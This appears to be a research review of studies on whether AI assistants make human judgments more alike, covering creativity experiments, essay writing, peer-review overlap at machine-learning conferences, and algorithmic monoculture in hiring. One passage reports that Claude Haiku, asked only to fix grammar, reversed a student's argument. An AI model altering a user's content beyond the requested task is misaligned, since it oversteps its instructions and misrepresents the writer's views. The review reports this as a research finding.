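Two teams have combined experiments like these in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical average of results from separate studies. Both express each result as the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation. (Hedges' $g$ and Cohen's $d$ are two versions of this, and $g$ includes a correction for small samples.)

| | Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) | de Rooij and Biskjaer |
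|---|---|---|
| Studies | 4 | 19 |
| Effect sizes | 6 | 61 |
| Latest studies included | May 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Pooled effect of AI | $g=-0.863$ for diversity | $d=0.334$ for similarity |

The signs differ only because one team measured diversity and the other similarity. The second figure comes from *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the work. If scores follow a bell curve, the first estimate means the average piece made with AI is less distinctive than 81% of pieces made without it, and the second means it is less distinctive than 63%. If AI had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

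The larger estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only six results. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.33 to −0.40, and removing one outlying result shrinks the estimate to −0.656. The interval describes the average effect, and individual experiments vary much more. The variation that Holzner and colleagues report implies that a new experiment might plausibly find anything from a fall in diversity of 2.5 standard deviations to a rise of 0.8.

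One of their four studies, listed as *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, may also not belong. The question was how alike people become when they use a model, but this study compares stories by people with stories by 60 models, so it measures how alike the models are. The gap is likely to be wider for models on their own than for people using them, because people edit or ignore much of what a model offers.

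The newer analysis covers a broader mix of work. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describes its four categories: open-ended tests such as listing uses for a paperclip, generating ideas for a defined problem, writing, and visual art. The analysis also includes studies of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport. Adding categories with weaker effects lowers the average, so the two estimates probably differ partly because they cover different tasks.

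Both numbers are divided by the standard deviation, which can make a tiny difference look substantial, so they don't directly measure how similar two people's ideas become. Terwiesch and colleagues found a gap of only 0.018 in average similarity between the Dutch students' uses for everyday objects and GPT-3's, but it amounted to a $d$ of 0.38, slightly more than the pooled effect in the newer analysis. In the same set of comparisons, $d$ was as high as 5.5 for business ideas from GPT-4.

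The estimate of 0.334 is the better guide to the average experiment because it draws on far more experiments. The results by type of task are more useful to an insurer. Finding what is wrong with a claim is closer to solving a defined problem than to thinking of uses for a paperclip, so the insurer should expect an above-average effect.

### When an assistant changes what people argue

Most of these experiments measured how similar the texts were, but not which side each writer took. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) measured both in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They paid 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five, chosen at random, had to write without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or staying neutral.

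Of the 55 people with access to the model, the researchers classed 28 as light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with it, and 27 as heavy users. Twelve of the light users had refused to let it write anything. When the researchers mapped the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, while the light users' essays were spread out much like those written without AI. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without access.

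This result concerns the essays' verdicts, so it is closer to an insurer's problem than a finding of similar phrasing would be. But participants chose how heavily to use the model. Those with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway.

However, the random assignment of access limits how much self-selection can explain. If the model changed nobody's position, the two randomized groups should contain about the same share of neutral essays. To offset the heavy users, the light users would then have to write neutral essays only about a third as often as people without access. A difference that large is possible in groups this small, but it would be surprising. Less self-selection, combined with a real effect of the model, fits the result more easily. The classification could also be a weakness, since GPT-4o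 might classify another model's cautious prose as neutral even when the essay takes a side.

A second part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to three models. The students' revisions were small and moved the essays in various directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, toward supporting self-driving cars.

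Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change the argument. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, and that America was perhaps not ready for them. In Claude Haiku's corrected version, the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages. The comparison shows what changes a model offers, but students had no chance to reject them, so the first experiment is a better guide to what people accept.

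Heavy users in the first experiment said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with their essays as people who had written alone were with theirs. An insurer that surveyed its staff about their satisfaction with the assistant could easily miss a change in the staff's conclusions.

### Experiments in which AI ideas did not narrow people's own

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found that AI ideas widened the range of people's ideas in an experiment much larger than most. Their 844 volunteers thought of creative uses for a tire, a shoe, a table, a bottle and a pair of pants. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas by creativity. The set contained no ideas from ChatGPT, a few or many, depending on the condition, and the AI ideas were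 either labeled as such or unlabeled.

The human examples came from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas could pass from one person to the next in chains that restarted after 20 answers. Answers across the whole condition were more varied with many AI examples than with none. Cliff's delta, which is 0 when two conditions don't differ and 1 when every value in one exceeds every value in the other, was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. Individual answers were no more creative.

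The chains suggest that this happened because participants had been copying one another and ChatGPT brought in ideas from outside. When people saw only human examples, their answers grew more alike along the chain. On a scale from 0 for identical ideas to 100 for unrelated ones, the distance between answers fell by 0.39 points per step, or about 7 points over a chain. When people saw many AI examples, the distance rose slightly, by 0.14 to 0.18 points per step.

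Holzner and colleagues used this experiment when they compared the creativity of people and models but left it out of their diversity estimate. Including it would have made that estimate smaller.

The randomized experiments in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also did not show the expected narrowing. Some participants received lists of ideas from a language model while they worked, and as a group their ideas were about as varied as those of people without this help. The researchers worried that people might go on producing similar ideas after they stopped using the model. de Rooij and Biskjaer found preliminary signs of such a lasting effect in the few studies that tested for it.

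*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* provides a different kind of counterexample. It found that artists who adopted image generators contributed new ideas faster than artists who didn't, once the open-source generator Stable Diffusion was available. At first, a small group using another generator, Midjourney, supplied most of the new ideas, but the contributors later became more varied. These artists chose to use AI, so they may have been more inventive to begin with. A count of new ideas also doesn't measure how varied the work is overall, since a few artists can produce new ideas while most artists' work becomes more alike.

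### Which features of a task predict narrowing

The experiments differed in what people received from the model and also in what the comparison group had:

| Experiment | Help from the model | Comparison group | Variety across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He | Suggested text for an essay | Wrote alone | Lower with InstructGPT, unchanged with GPT-3 |
| Anderson, Shah and Kreminski | Conversation with ChatGPT | Deck of cards | Lower |
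| Doshi and Hauser | One to five story ideas | Wrote alone | Lower |
| Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch | Conversation with ChatGPT | Own ideas or web search | Lower in 37 of 45 comparisons |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Many AI ideas among human ones | Ideas from earlier participants | Higher |
| *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* | Lists of ideas | No AI | About the same |

Much of the disagreement among these experiments comes from their different comparison groups. People who work alone start with very varied ideas, so a shared source can only make those ideas more alike. People who have read one another's ideas have already lost some of that variety, and a model can restore it by suggesting something none of them had thought of. An assistant is more likely to narrow what an insurer's fraud readers find if they read claims separately, whereas a team that has discussed suspicious claims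 for ten years could benefit from an outside source.

It also matters whether the model's own words end up in the final text. The added similarity in Padmakumar and He's essays came from those words, and the heavy users in the experiment on money and happiness were the ones who converged. In the two experiments that found no narrowing, people read AI ideas and then wrote down an idea of their own. This does not always prevent narrowing, because Doshi and Hauser's participants also received only ideas, and their stories still became more alike.

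Narrowing seems greatest when the problem is specific but has many possible answers. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more narrowing in constrained tasks, but the experiment in Lee and Chung's data that showed no clear drop in variety was apparently too constrained. Terwiesch and colleagues' comparisons also fit this pattern, with the largest gaps for business ideas about reusing materials and the smallest for uses of everyday objects. However, the objects task used GPT-3 and the business task used GPT-4, so the model may account for some of the difference.

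Finally, the effect on variety may depend on the model's role in the conversation. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote down an idea, worked on it with a model and submitted a revised version. Ideas became less varied when the model made suggestions or led the conversation, but not when it asked questions. The analysis was exploratory, and it measured variety by the distance from each revised idea to the average of everyone's *first* ideas. If the revised ideas had all become similar to each other but different from the first ones, this measure could have counted them as more diverse.

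Checking a claim for fraud has several features associated with narrowing. The question is specific, many different things could be wrong, and every reader gives the assistant the same file. The risk of narrowing would be greatest if the assistant also drafted the report. These experiments are a less direct guide to judgments about payment amounts, because almost all of them measured ideas and texts rather than numbers.

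### From paid strangers to employees

Many of the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and most worked on a task for a short time with nothing at stake. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 70% of experiments on AI and work use simple, well-defined tasks. It counts a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features, which are the knowledge the task requires, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much context it needs. Few brainstorming tests would meet that standard, though valuing an old roof in a town with two builders might. An adjuster who knows both builders has information that no model can give to everyone else.

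Paid participants also have little reason to improve on what the model gives them. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that some of the gains in experiments may come from "passive pasting", where people submit the model's output unchanged. An adjuster who has to defend a payment to an angry customer might read the output more critically. But doing real work doesn't guarantee this, since people at Procter & Gamble also copied the model's output.

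Direct evidence about people in business is thin. Holzner and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.866 for participants with a business background, but the confidence interval, from −1.93 to 0.20, is too wide to show whether their ideas narrow more or less than other people's. de Rooij and Biskjaer found a small but significant effect in studies of published work as well as in the laboratory, though from few studies. High-stakes writing also seems to be affected. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared college admission statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after AI tools became available. They report in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening in the AI Era* that varied wording has become a poorer sign of varied ideas.

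The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect among employees than for its size. Staff use one assistant, often with the same instructions from the employer, which would make narrowing stronger in a company than in an experiment. They also use it every day, so any lasting influence has time to build up. But colleagues have had the same training and have read one another's reports for years, so they probably start out more alike than strangers on the internet. This would make narrowing weaker, because they have less variety to lose.

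## Peer review: whether several readers still find different problems

Journals and scientific conferences routinely ask several experts to judge the same paper separately, which the insurer has to arrange specially for an audit. Usually two to four reviewers each write a critique, and often they also give a score. Some journals and several large machine learning conferences publish these reviews, and the public record begins years before ChatGPT. Researchers can therefore compare how different professionals judged the same paper in real work rather than in an experiment. This makes peer review the best-measured case of narrowing in professional judgment.

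The record has one large gap. Reviewers seldom state whether they used AI, so researchers mostly have to guess from the text.

### Turning reviews into lists of problems

Embeddings are a poor way to tell whether two reviewers raise the same objection, because any two reviews of one paper share a subject and a vocabulary. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) compared the objections themselves, in about 510,000 reviews of 157,000 papers from three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML) and five journals or journal families.

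A language model, GPT-6 Luna, first reads one review at a time and lists its *claims*, where a claim is one problem that the paper's authors would answer with one fix. It copies the reviewer's words for each claim, adds a short paraphrase, and skips praise. A separate run of the model then receives only the lists from all the reviews of a paper and groups the claims that a single fix would answer. For example, if one reviewer objects that a paper never compares its method with a rival called DPO, and another asks why DPO is missing, their claims count as one problem. If they named different missing rivals, the claims would count as two problems.

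An insurer could treat its fraud readers' reports in the same way. Suppose that one reader finds four problems with a claim and another finds eight, and that two of these are the same. Gusev's measure, the *overlap coefficient*, divides the number of shared problems by the length of the shorter list:

$$o(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{\min(|G_A|,|G_B|)}$$

Here $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of problems in reports $A$ and $B$. The two readers have an overlap of 2/4, or 50%. With more than two readers, the overlap is the average over all pairs.

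The coefficient can rise just because lists get shorter. If the first reader had missed one of the problems that only they found, the overlap would be 2/3, even though the readers would share no more problems than before. Gusev therefore also counted shared problems among pairs of reviews with the same two list lengths, and the main results kept their direction.

The extraction step did well against human labels. The model's quotations included at least part of 96.7% of the 1,930 separate criticisms that researchers had already marked in 218 reviews. Only other models have checked the grouping step. Judged against the majority vote of three of them, 84% of the links GPT-6 Luna made between claims were right, and it found 78% of the links it should have found. It also rarely merged unrelated complaints, since the overlap was 0.2% or less when Gusev mixed reviews of four different papers. But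 when each of the four models did both steps on the same sample, average overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8% depending on the model, so the measure is better suited to comparisons than to stating the absolute level of agreement among reviewers.

### A sharp rise at ICLR

ICLR takes place in the spring, so people wrote their reviews for the 2027 conference in the fall of 2026. Gusev collected them eight days after they became public and compared them with reviews from the same stage of the previous round:

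| Average at ICLR | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two reviews | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems in one review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Problems that two reviews share | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| New problems in a third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

The overlap almost doubled, but authors and editors lost less than that suggests. The share of problems in a third review that the first two had not raised fell from about 85% in 2026 to about 75% in 2027. Three reviews contained as many different problems as 2.8 reviews with no overlap in 2026, and as many as 2.6 in 2027. The averages also imply that the number of problems raised by all three reviewers rose from about 0.15 to 0.35 per paper.

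Reviewers have long differed widely. Gusev cites a 1990 study by Fiske and Fogg, which found that two reviewers of a paper usually had no criticism in common. At ICLR, overlap stayed between 8.9% and 10.8% from 2020 to 2025, though those figures come from final reviews and aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. Other venues have changed less. Overlap rose from 8.0% to 9.1% at NeurIPS between 2024 and 2025, and from 8.4% to 11.6% at ICML between 2025 and 2026. Among the journals, the open-access publisher F1000 had the largest increase, 5.8 percentage points between 2019–2023 and 2026, while overlap at *BMC Medicine* did not rise.

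Other things changed at ICLR between the two rounds. The sample of papers doubled, from 19,461 to 40,559, which must have required many more reviewers. The review form, which had asked for a paper's weaknesses, now asked for "critical weaknesses". Reviewers who concentrate on the most serious flaws may well pick the same ones. The new wording probably isn't the full explanation, because reviews contained as many problems as before, but nobody has tested its effect.

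The objections have also changed. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% of claims at ICLR in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, while requests for more rigorous statistics rose from 2% to 7%. Ghosh and colleagues, whom Gusev cites, found that AI reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms from appendices rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. Many reviewers now seem to take objections as well as wording from AI.

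### Comparing reviews that a detector flags with those it doesn't

To connect the overlap with AI use, Gusev ran every review through MELD, a program that detects AI-written text. MELD flagged 62.7% of the reviews for ICLR 2027, using a threshold at which it flagged only about one in a thousand reviews from before 2023.

In that round, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 27.5% on average, compared with 14.5% for two unflagged reviews. But this comparison mixes different papers. If a paper has one glaring flaw, its reviewers will agree about it whether or not they use AI, and such papers may attract more flagged reviews. Gusev therefore took papers with at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews, and compared the two kinds of pairs within each paper. Flagged pairs overlapped more, by an average of 3.0 points at ICLR in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027 (95% confidence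 interval for the later period: 3.9 to 5.1). A regression that can also use papers with only three reviews estimated a gap of 7.7 points for the later period at ICLR, and 5.4 points for the journals together.

Style can account for only part of the gap. If AI-written claims all sound alike, the model that groups them may match them more easily. To test this, Gusev had GPT-6 Luna rewrite two human reviews of each of 600 older papers while keeping their content. Overlap rose by 0.5 points when the model polished the language and by 0.9 points when it rewrote each review from an outline.

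The detector might also give high scores to reviewers who raise common objections, whether or not they use AI. Such reviewers existed before ChatGPT, so Gusev repeated the comparison on ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023, treating the 45% with the highest detector scores as flagged. In 2020, pairs of high-scoring reviews overlapped by 3.3 points less than the other pairs, and by 2023 the difference was close to zero (0.2 points), so a high score alone doesn't produce the gap. A second detector, GigaCheck, gave gaps of 2.2 and 5.4 points for the two later periods at ICLR. However, the detectors give different estimates of how common AI text is. GigaCheck flagged only 16.8% of the 2027 reviews, and MELD flags about 40% of human reviews that a model has only polished.

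These checks make it likely that reviews written with AI share more content. They don't prove that AI is the cause, because reviewers choose whether to use it. A reviewer with only an hour to spare and a paper outside their field may both use a chatbot and raise only the obvious objections. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. The test on older reviews can't rule out this explanation either, because hurried reviewers in 2020 had no chatbot to use, so their reviews wouldn't show signs of one.

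Flagged reviews also don't account for the whole rise. Between 2026 and 2027, the overlap between two unflagged reviews rose from 10.8% to 14.5%. If all pairs had changed by that much, the total would have risen by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews. The 3.7 points could have nothing to do with AI, or reviewers may be taking objections from a chatbot and rewording them, which no text detector would flag. Gusev offers the second explanation only as speculation. For an insurer, that possibility is a reason to log the assistant's output to each fraud reader instead of relying on a detector.

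### Similar reviews of different papers

AI could also narrow reviewing by leading people to say much the same about every paper. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, call this part of a "hivemind effect". Using all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, they compared the embeddings of reviews of different papers. The detector Pangram had classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The average similarity was 0.486 among these and 0.467 among the rest, which included reviews written by people with some help from AI.

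The difference is small. AI-generated reviews are also longer, and among reviews of similar length the difference shrinks to 0.480 against 0.471. But it appeared in all 21 subject areas. It also grew slightly when the researchers kept only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so boilerplate summaries don't explain it.

The researchers measured agreement between reviews of the same paper only in a simulation, where GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 ICLR papers. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the conference's own reviews. For weaknesses and questions alone, the figures were 0.835 and 0.658. But both models used one fixed prompt, which made their reviews more uniform than the AI-generated reviews people submit. Claude's most common phrase, "how does the method handle", appeared in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while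 the most common phrase in submitted AI-generated reviews appeared in only 0.8% of them.

Embeddings can also miss changes in what reviewers object to, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. Gusev calculated embedding similarity for reviews of the same ICLR paper, using a rescaled measure. Similarity had been rising since before ChatGPT, but it barely changed between 2026 and 2027 (0.65 to 0.66), while the overlap in the problems reviewers raised almost doubled.

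The management journal *Organization Science* has examined its own reviews for another kind of narrowness, in the topics they emphasize. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used Pangram to estimate how much of each of 10,389 reviews from 2021 onward was AI-written, and counted words associated with five topics: theory, contribution, clarity, data and empirical methods. It compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's usual emphasis. Going from a fully human to a fully AI-written review increased the share of theory words by 0.25 standard deviations and reduced the share of data words by 0.28.

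The researchers then plotted each review by its mix of topics. Reviews that were at least 70% AI-written occupied a smaller area than human ones. Because a larger group spreads over a larger area, they repeated the comparison with 188 reviews of each kind, and the difference remained. The plot's two axes capture about 61% of the variation in topics.

The word lists make this evidence hard to interpret. The online appendix to *More Versus Better* counts "framework" and "mechanism" as theory words. A model that uses those words often would appear to focus more on theory, even when its objection was about the data. Similar topics also don't imply the same criticism, since two reviewers can both write about theory and find different faults in it.

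Gartenberg and colleagues found little evidence that AI-written reviews change what gets published. Manuscripts with more AI-written reviews were rejected at about the same rate as others, and the researchers think editors probably ignore those reviews or rely on the human ones. But the estimate is imprecise. In their most detailed model, replacing entirely human reviews with entirely AI-written ones could change the rejection rate by anywhere from −8 to +17 percentage points.

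The scores at ICLR also suggest that decision-makers give AI reviews less weight. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 papers with at least one AI-generated review and at least one other review. The other reviews gave a randomly chosen accepted paper a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI-generated reviews. Part of this gap arises because papers had more of the other reviews, and averages of more reviews are more reliable. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. If decision-makers do discount AI reviews, they limit the damage to their decisions, but a paper with three reviewers may then get only two useful opinions.

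### Why it matters how many reviewers use AI

One AI reviewer can add variety to a panel even if several would reduce it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each AI worked alone and could read the paper's data and code.

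The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised problems that no human reviewer raised, and 82% of those were correct.

To measure repetition, the researchers paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. A pair matched if both criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. A language model did the matching, and the researchers corrected the totals for its error rate. The match rate was 20.9% for two AI reviewers, 3.4% for two humans, and 5.1% for a human and an AI.

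The sixfold difference between AI and human reviewers exaggerates how much more the AI reviewers repeat one another. If two reviewers each raise four problems and have two in common, they match on 2 of 16 possible pairs of criticisms, or 12.5%. If they each raise nine and have two in common, they match on 2 of 81, or 2.5%. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while the humans averaged 8.8. A more informative measure is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also raised. Between humans, this was 25.8%. For two AI reviewers, the published averages imply at most about 88%, so the difference is closer to threefold. That is still large, especially since the AI reviewers used models from three companies.

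Replacing one human with one AI barely changes a panel's variety, because the AI repeats a human only slightly more often than another human would. The AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human's criticisms, hardly more than the 25.8% that a second human raised. A panel of three has three pairs of reviewers, and averaging their matching rates shows what happens as the number of AI reviewers grows:

| Panel | Average matching rate |
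|---|---|
| Three humans | 3.4% |
| Two humans and one AI | 4.5% |
| One human and two AIs | 10.4% |
| Three AIs | 20.9% |

Most of the repetition arises between AI reviewers, so its extent depends mainly on how often two of them read the same paper. As with the petitions on Change.org, such pairs become common much faster than AI use does. At ICLR, the share of reviews flagged by MELD rose from 17.8% in 2025 to 62.7% in 2027, about 3.5-fold. The share of pairs in which both reviews were flagged rose from 3.6% to 40.4%, about 11-fold.

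A pilot can therefore be misleading. If a fifth of the insurer's fraud readers try an assistant, both readers will have used it on only 4% of the claims that two people read. If four fifths use it a year later, that share rises to 64%. An audit during the pilot might find almost no extra repetition, and might even find more variety, because the assistant flags problems that people miss.

The matching rates come from AI systems that reviewed papers on their own. Reviewers who consult an AI system can reject its objections and add their own, so their reviews should overlap less than reviews written by AI alone. Gusev found a gap of a few points between flagged and unflagged reviews, which fits this, although the gap is based on a different measure.

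### The randomized trial at ICML

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at ICML 2026 that, unlike the evidence so far, randomly varied what reviewers did. The conference had two policies. The conservative policy banned language models, while the permissive one allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or find its strengths and weaknesses.

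Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organizers switched a random 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The results were almost identical:

| | Conservative | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

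The only clear differences were that the reviews were about 7% longer and that the senior reviewers in charge of each paper rated them very slightly higher. The organizers also randomly assigned one of the two policies to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either. On 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the average difference in score between the groups was 0.002 points.

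This seems to contradict the evidence of narrowing, possibly because the trial assigned policies on language model use, not the use itself. In an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way the policy prohibited. Pangram classed 58.8% of reviews of papers switched to the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% for the other papers. The ban therefore changed how reviewers worked, but it raised the share of reviews classed as human-written by only about 22 percentage points.

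A large effect on scores would still be detectable despite that dilution. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average scores runs from about −0.02 to 0.05. If the policy affected scores only by changing how many reviews were human-written, dividing the interval by 0.22 gives the effect of replacing a human-written review with one that contains AI text, which is roughly between −0.1 and 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 6. AI use of the kind found at ICML therefore probably doesn't make scores much higher or lower on average.

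But judgments can narrow without any change in the average. Scores of 2, 3 and 5 have the same mean as scores of 3, 3 and 4. Three reviewers could also keep their scores but all give the same reason, where before each gave a different one. The trial's main outcomes were decisions and averages of scores, confidence, length and quality. These outcomes don't measure how much the reviewers of one paper disagreed or how many criticisms they shared. Kim and colleagues report standard deviations for scores, but these describe differences between papers' average scores, not between reviewers of the same paper.

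Those standard deviations are still weak evidence about whether reviewers agree more. When reviewers of the same paper agree more, averaging their scores cancels out less of the variation, so the papers' averages should spread further apart. With four reviewers per paper, a rise in the correlation between two reviewers' scores from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase the standard deviation of the averages from 0.74 to about 0.81. The standard deviation was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy, so there is no sign of more agreement. However, AI may also discourage extreme scores, which would lower the standard deviation and could hide a rise in agreement.

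Even if every reviewer had complied, there might have been little narrowing, because the permissive policy mainly allowed AI for reading and polishing, and polishing raised overlap by only half a point in Gusev's test. Some reviewers under that policy went further: 24.2% admitted asking a model for feedback, questions or edge cases, and 14.8% for a paper's strengths or weaknesses. The trial is therefore good evidence that such a limited permission does not change scores or decisions, but poor evidence about what happens when reviewers get their objections from AI.

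The organizers could settle much of this with reviews they already have. Gusev measured the overlap of criticisms at ICML 2026 but couldn't compare the two policies, because the public record doesn't show which one applied to each review. By applying the same method to the policy assignments, the organizers could estimate the policy's effect on overlap without bias from reviewers' own choices. At ICML, two flagged reviews overlapped by 4.0 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. If AI use caused that whole gap, the permissive policy should have raised average overlap by roughly one point. A trial of nearly 17,000 papers is large enough to detect that difference.

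## Hiring: whether the same applicants are rejected everywhere

A rejected job applicant can try another employer, but the second application is worth much less if both employers screen applicants with the same software. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Systemic rejection* means that every employer a person applies to turns them down. The judges here are mostly companies rather than colleagues in one department, but the question is still whether their opinions of the same case differ.

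### The independence baseline

Some people fail everywhere by bad luck, so a count of such people proves little by itself. Suppose that three offices of the insurer hire their own adjusters, and that they reject 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%, of the people who apply to all three will get three rejections. In general, if position $j$ accepts a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance of failing at all $k$ positions is

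$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-s_j)$$

Averaging this over all applicants, each with their own list of positions, gives the *independence baseline*. If 25% of people are actually rejected by all three offices, the offices agree more often than they would by chance.

The excess doesn't show why employers agree. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants and share no software or information. Half of the applicants are strong and half are weak, and each employer rejects 20% of the strong ones and 80% of the weak ones. The baseline rate of rejection by all ten is 0.1%, but the actual rate is 5.4%, because the employers notice the same weaknesses. To attribute an excess to shared software, researchers need to know how good the applicants were or how employers without the software would have judged them.

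### Four million applications screened by one vendor

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for large employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The software assessed applicants by how they played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and was not a language-model assistant. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each application from 0 to 1, and the 41.8% that scored below 0.5 got no recommendation. The researchers treat this as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications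 and recruiters could not read them all, but they don't know what each employer did with the recommendations.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Even if every position had rejected half of its applicants, independent decisions would have produced only about 6% and 0.1%. The observed rate was above the baseline for independent decisions for every number of applications. The 4% is less precise than the 10% because it represents about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, while the 10% represents roughly 3,600 of 35,712 people.

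Employers rarely used the same model. Only 42 models served more than one company, and few people applied to two companies that shared one. But 12 of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. One poor performance therefore counted in every application to its clients during that time. Different models can reject the same applicants when they use the same information, and buying a separately trained model doesn't prevent this.

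For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom no company called back was close to the independence baseline. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive of centralized screening, in which companies share a vendor.

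This comparison is weaker than it seems because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would lead even unconnected employers to reject the same people. The pymetrics applicants were real people who surely varied in quality, and the data contain no separate measure of it. The study shows that rejections were correlated, but some of the correlation could reflect differences in the applicants' quality.

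The researchers also tested whether applicants could have avoided systemic rejection by applying more widely. The models always give the same score to the same game results, so pymetrics could calculate how people would have done at positions they never applied to. The researchers obtained these results for 939 randomly chosen applicants on 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, they then drew each person's applications at random from a smaller set, made up of models that shared an applicant with those the person had actually faced. These sets averaged 145 models. The rate of systemic rejection first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. Some people would need more than 25. The applicant who passed only 52 models would have about a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25 if they were picked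 at random from the full 495.

The records also show how combining positions can hide unequal treatment. Under US guidelines, a group's selection rate can prompt an investigation if it is below four fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, which is well within the limit. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions had received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. The analysis covers only the minority of applicants who stated their race.

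### Language models that screen résumés

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the study by Kim and colleagues that found models choosing the same wrong answers, also tested hiring, where shared errors could lead employers to reject the same people. The researchers had 20 models from five companies rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and they rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

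That figure probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. The researchers subtracted the same human rating from every model's rating, so a human who was too harsh on one résumé would make all 20 models appear too generous. Their multiple-choice tests have definite answers, so they avoid this problem. Among 349 models tested on 12,032 questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised this rate by about 7 percentage points, as did sharing an architecture.

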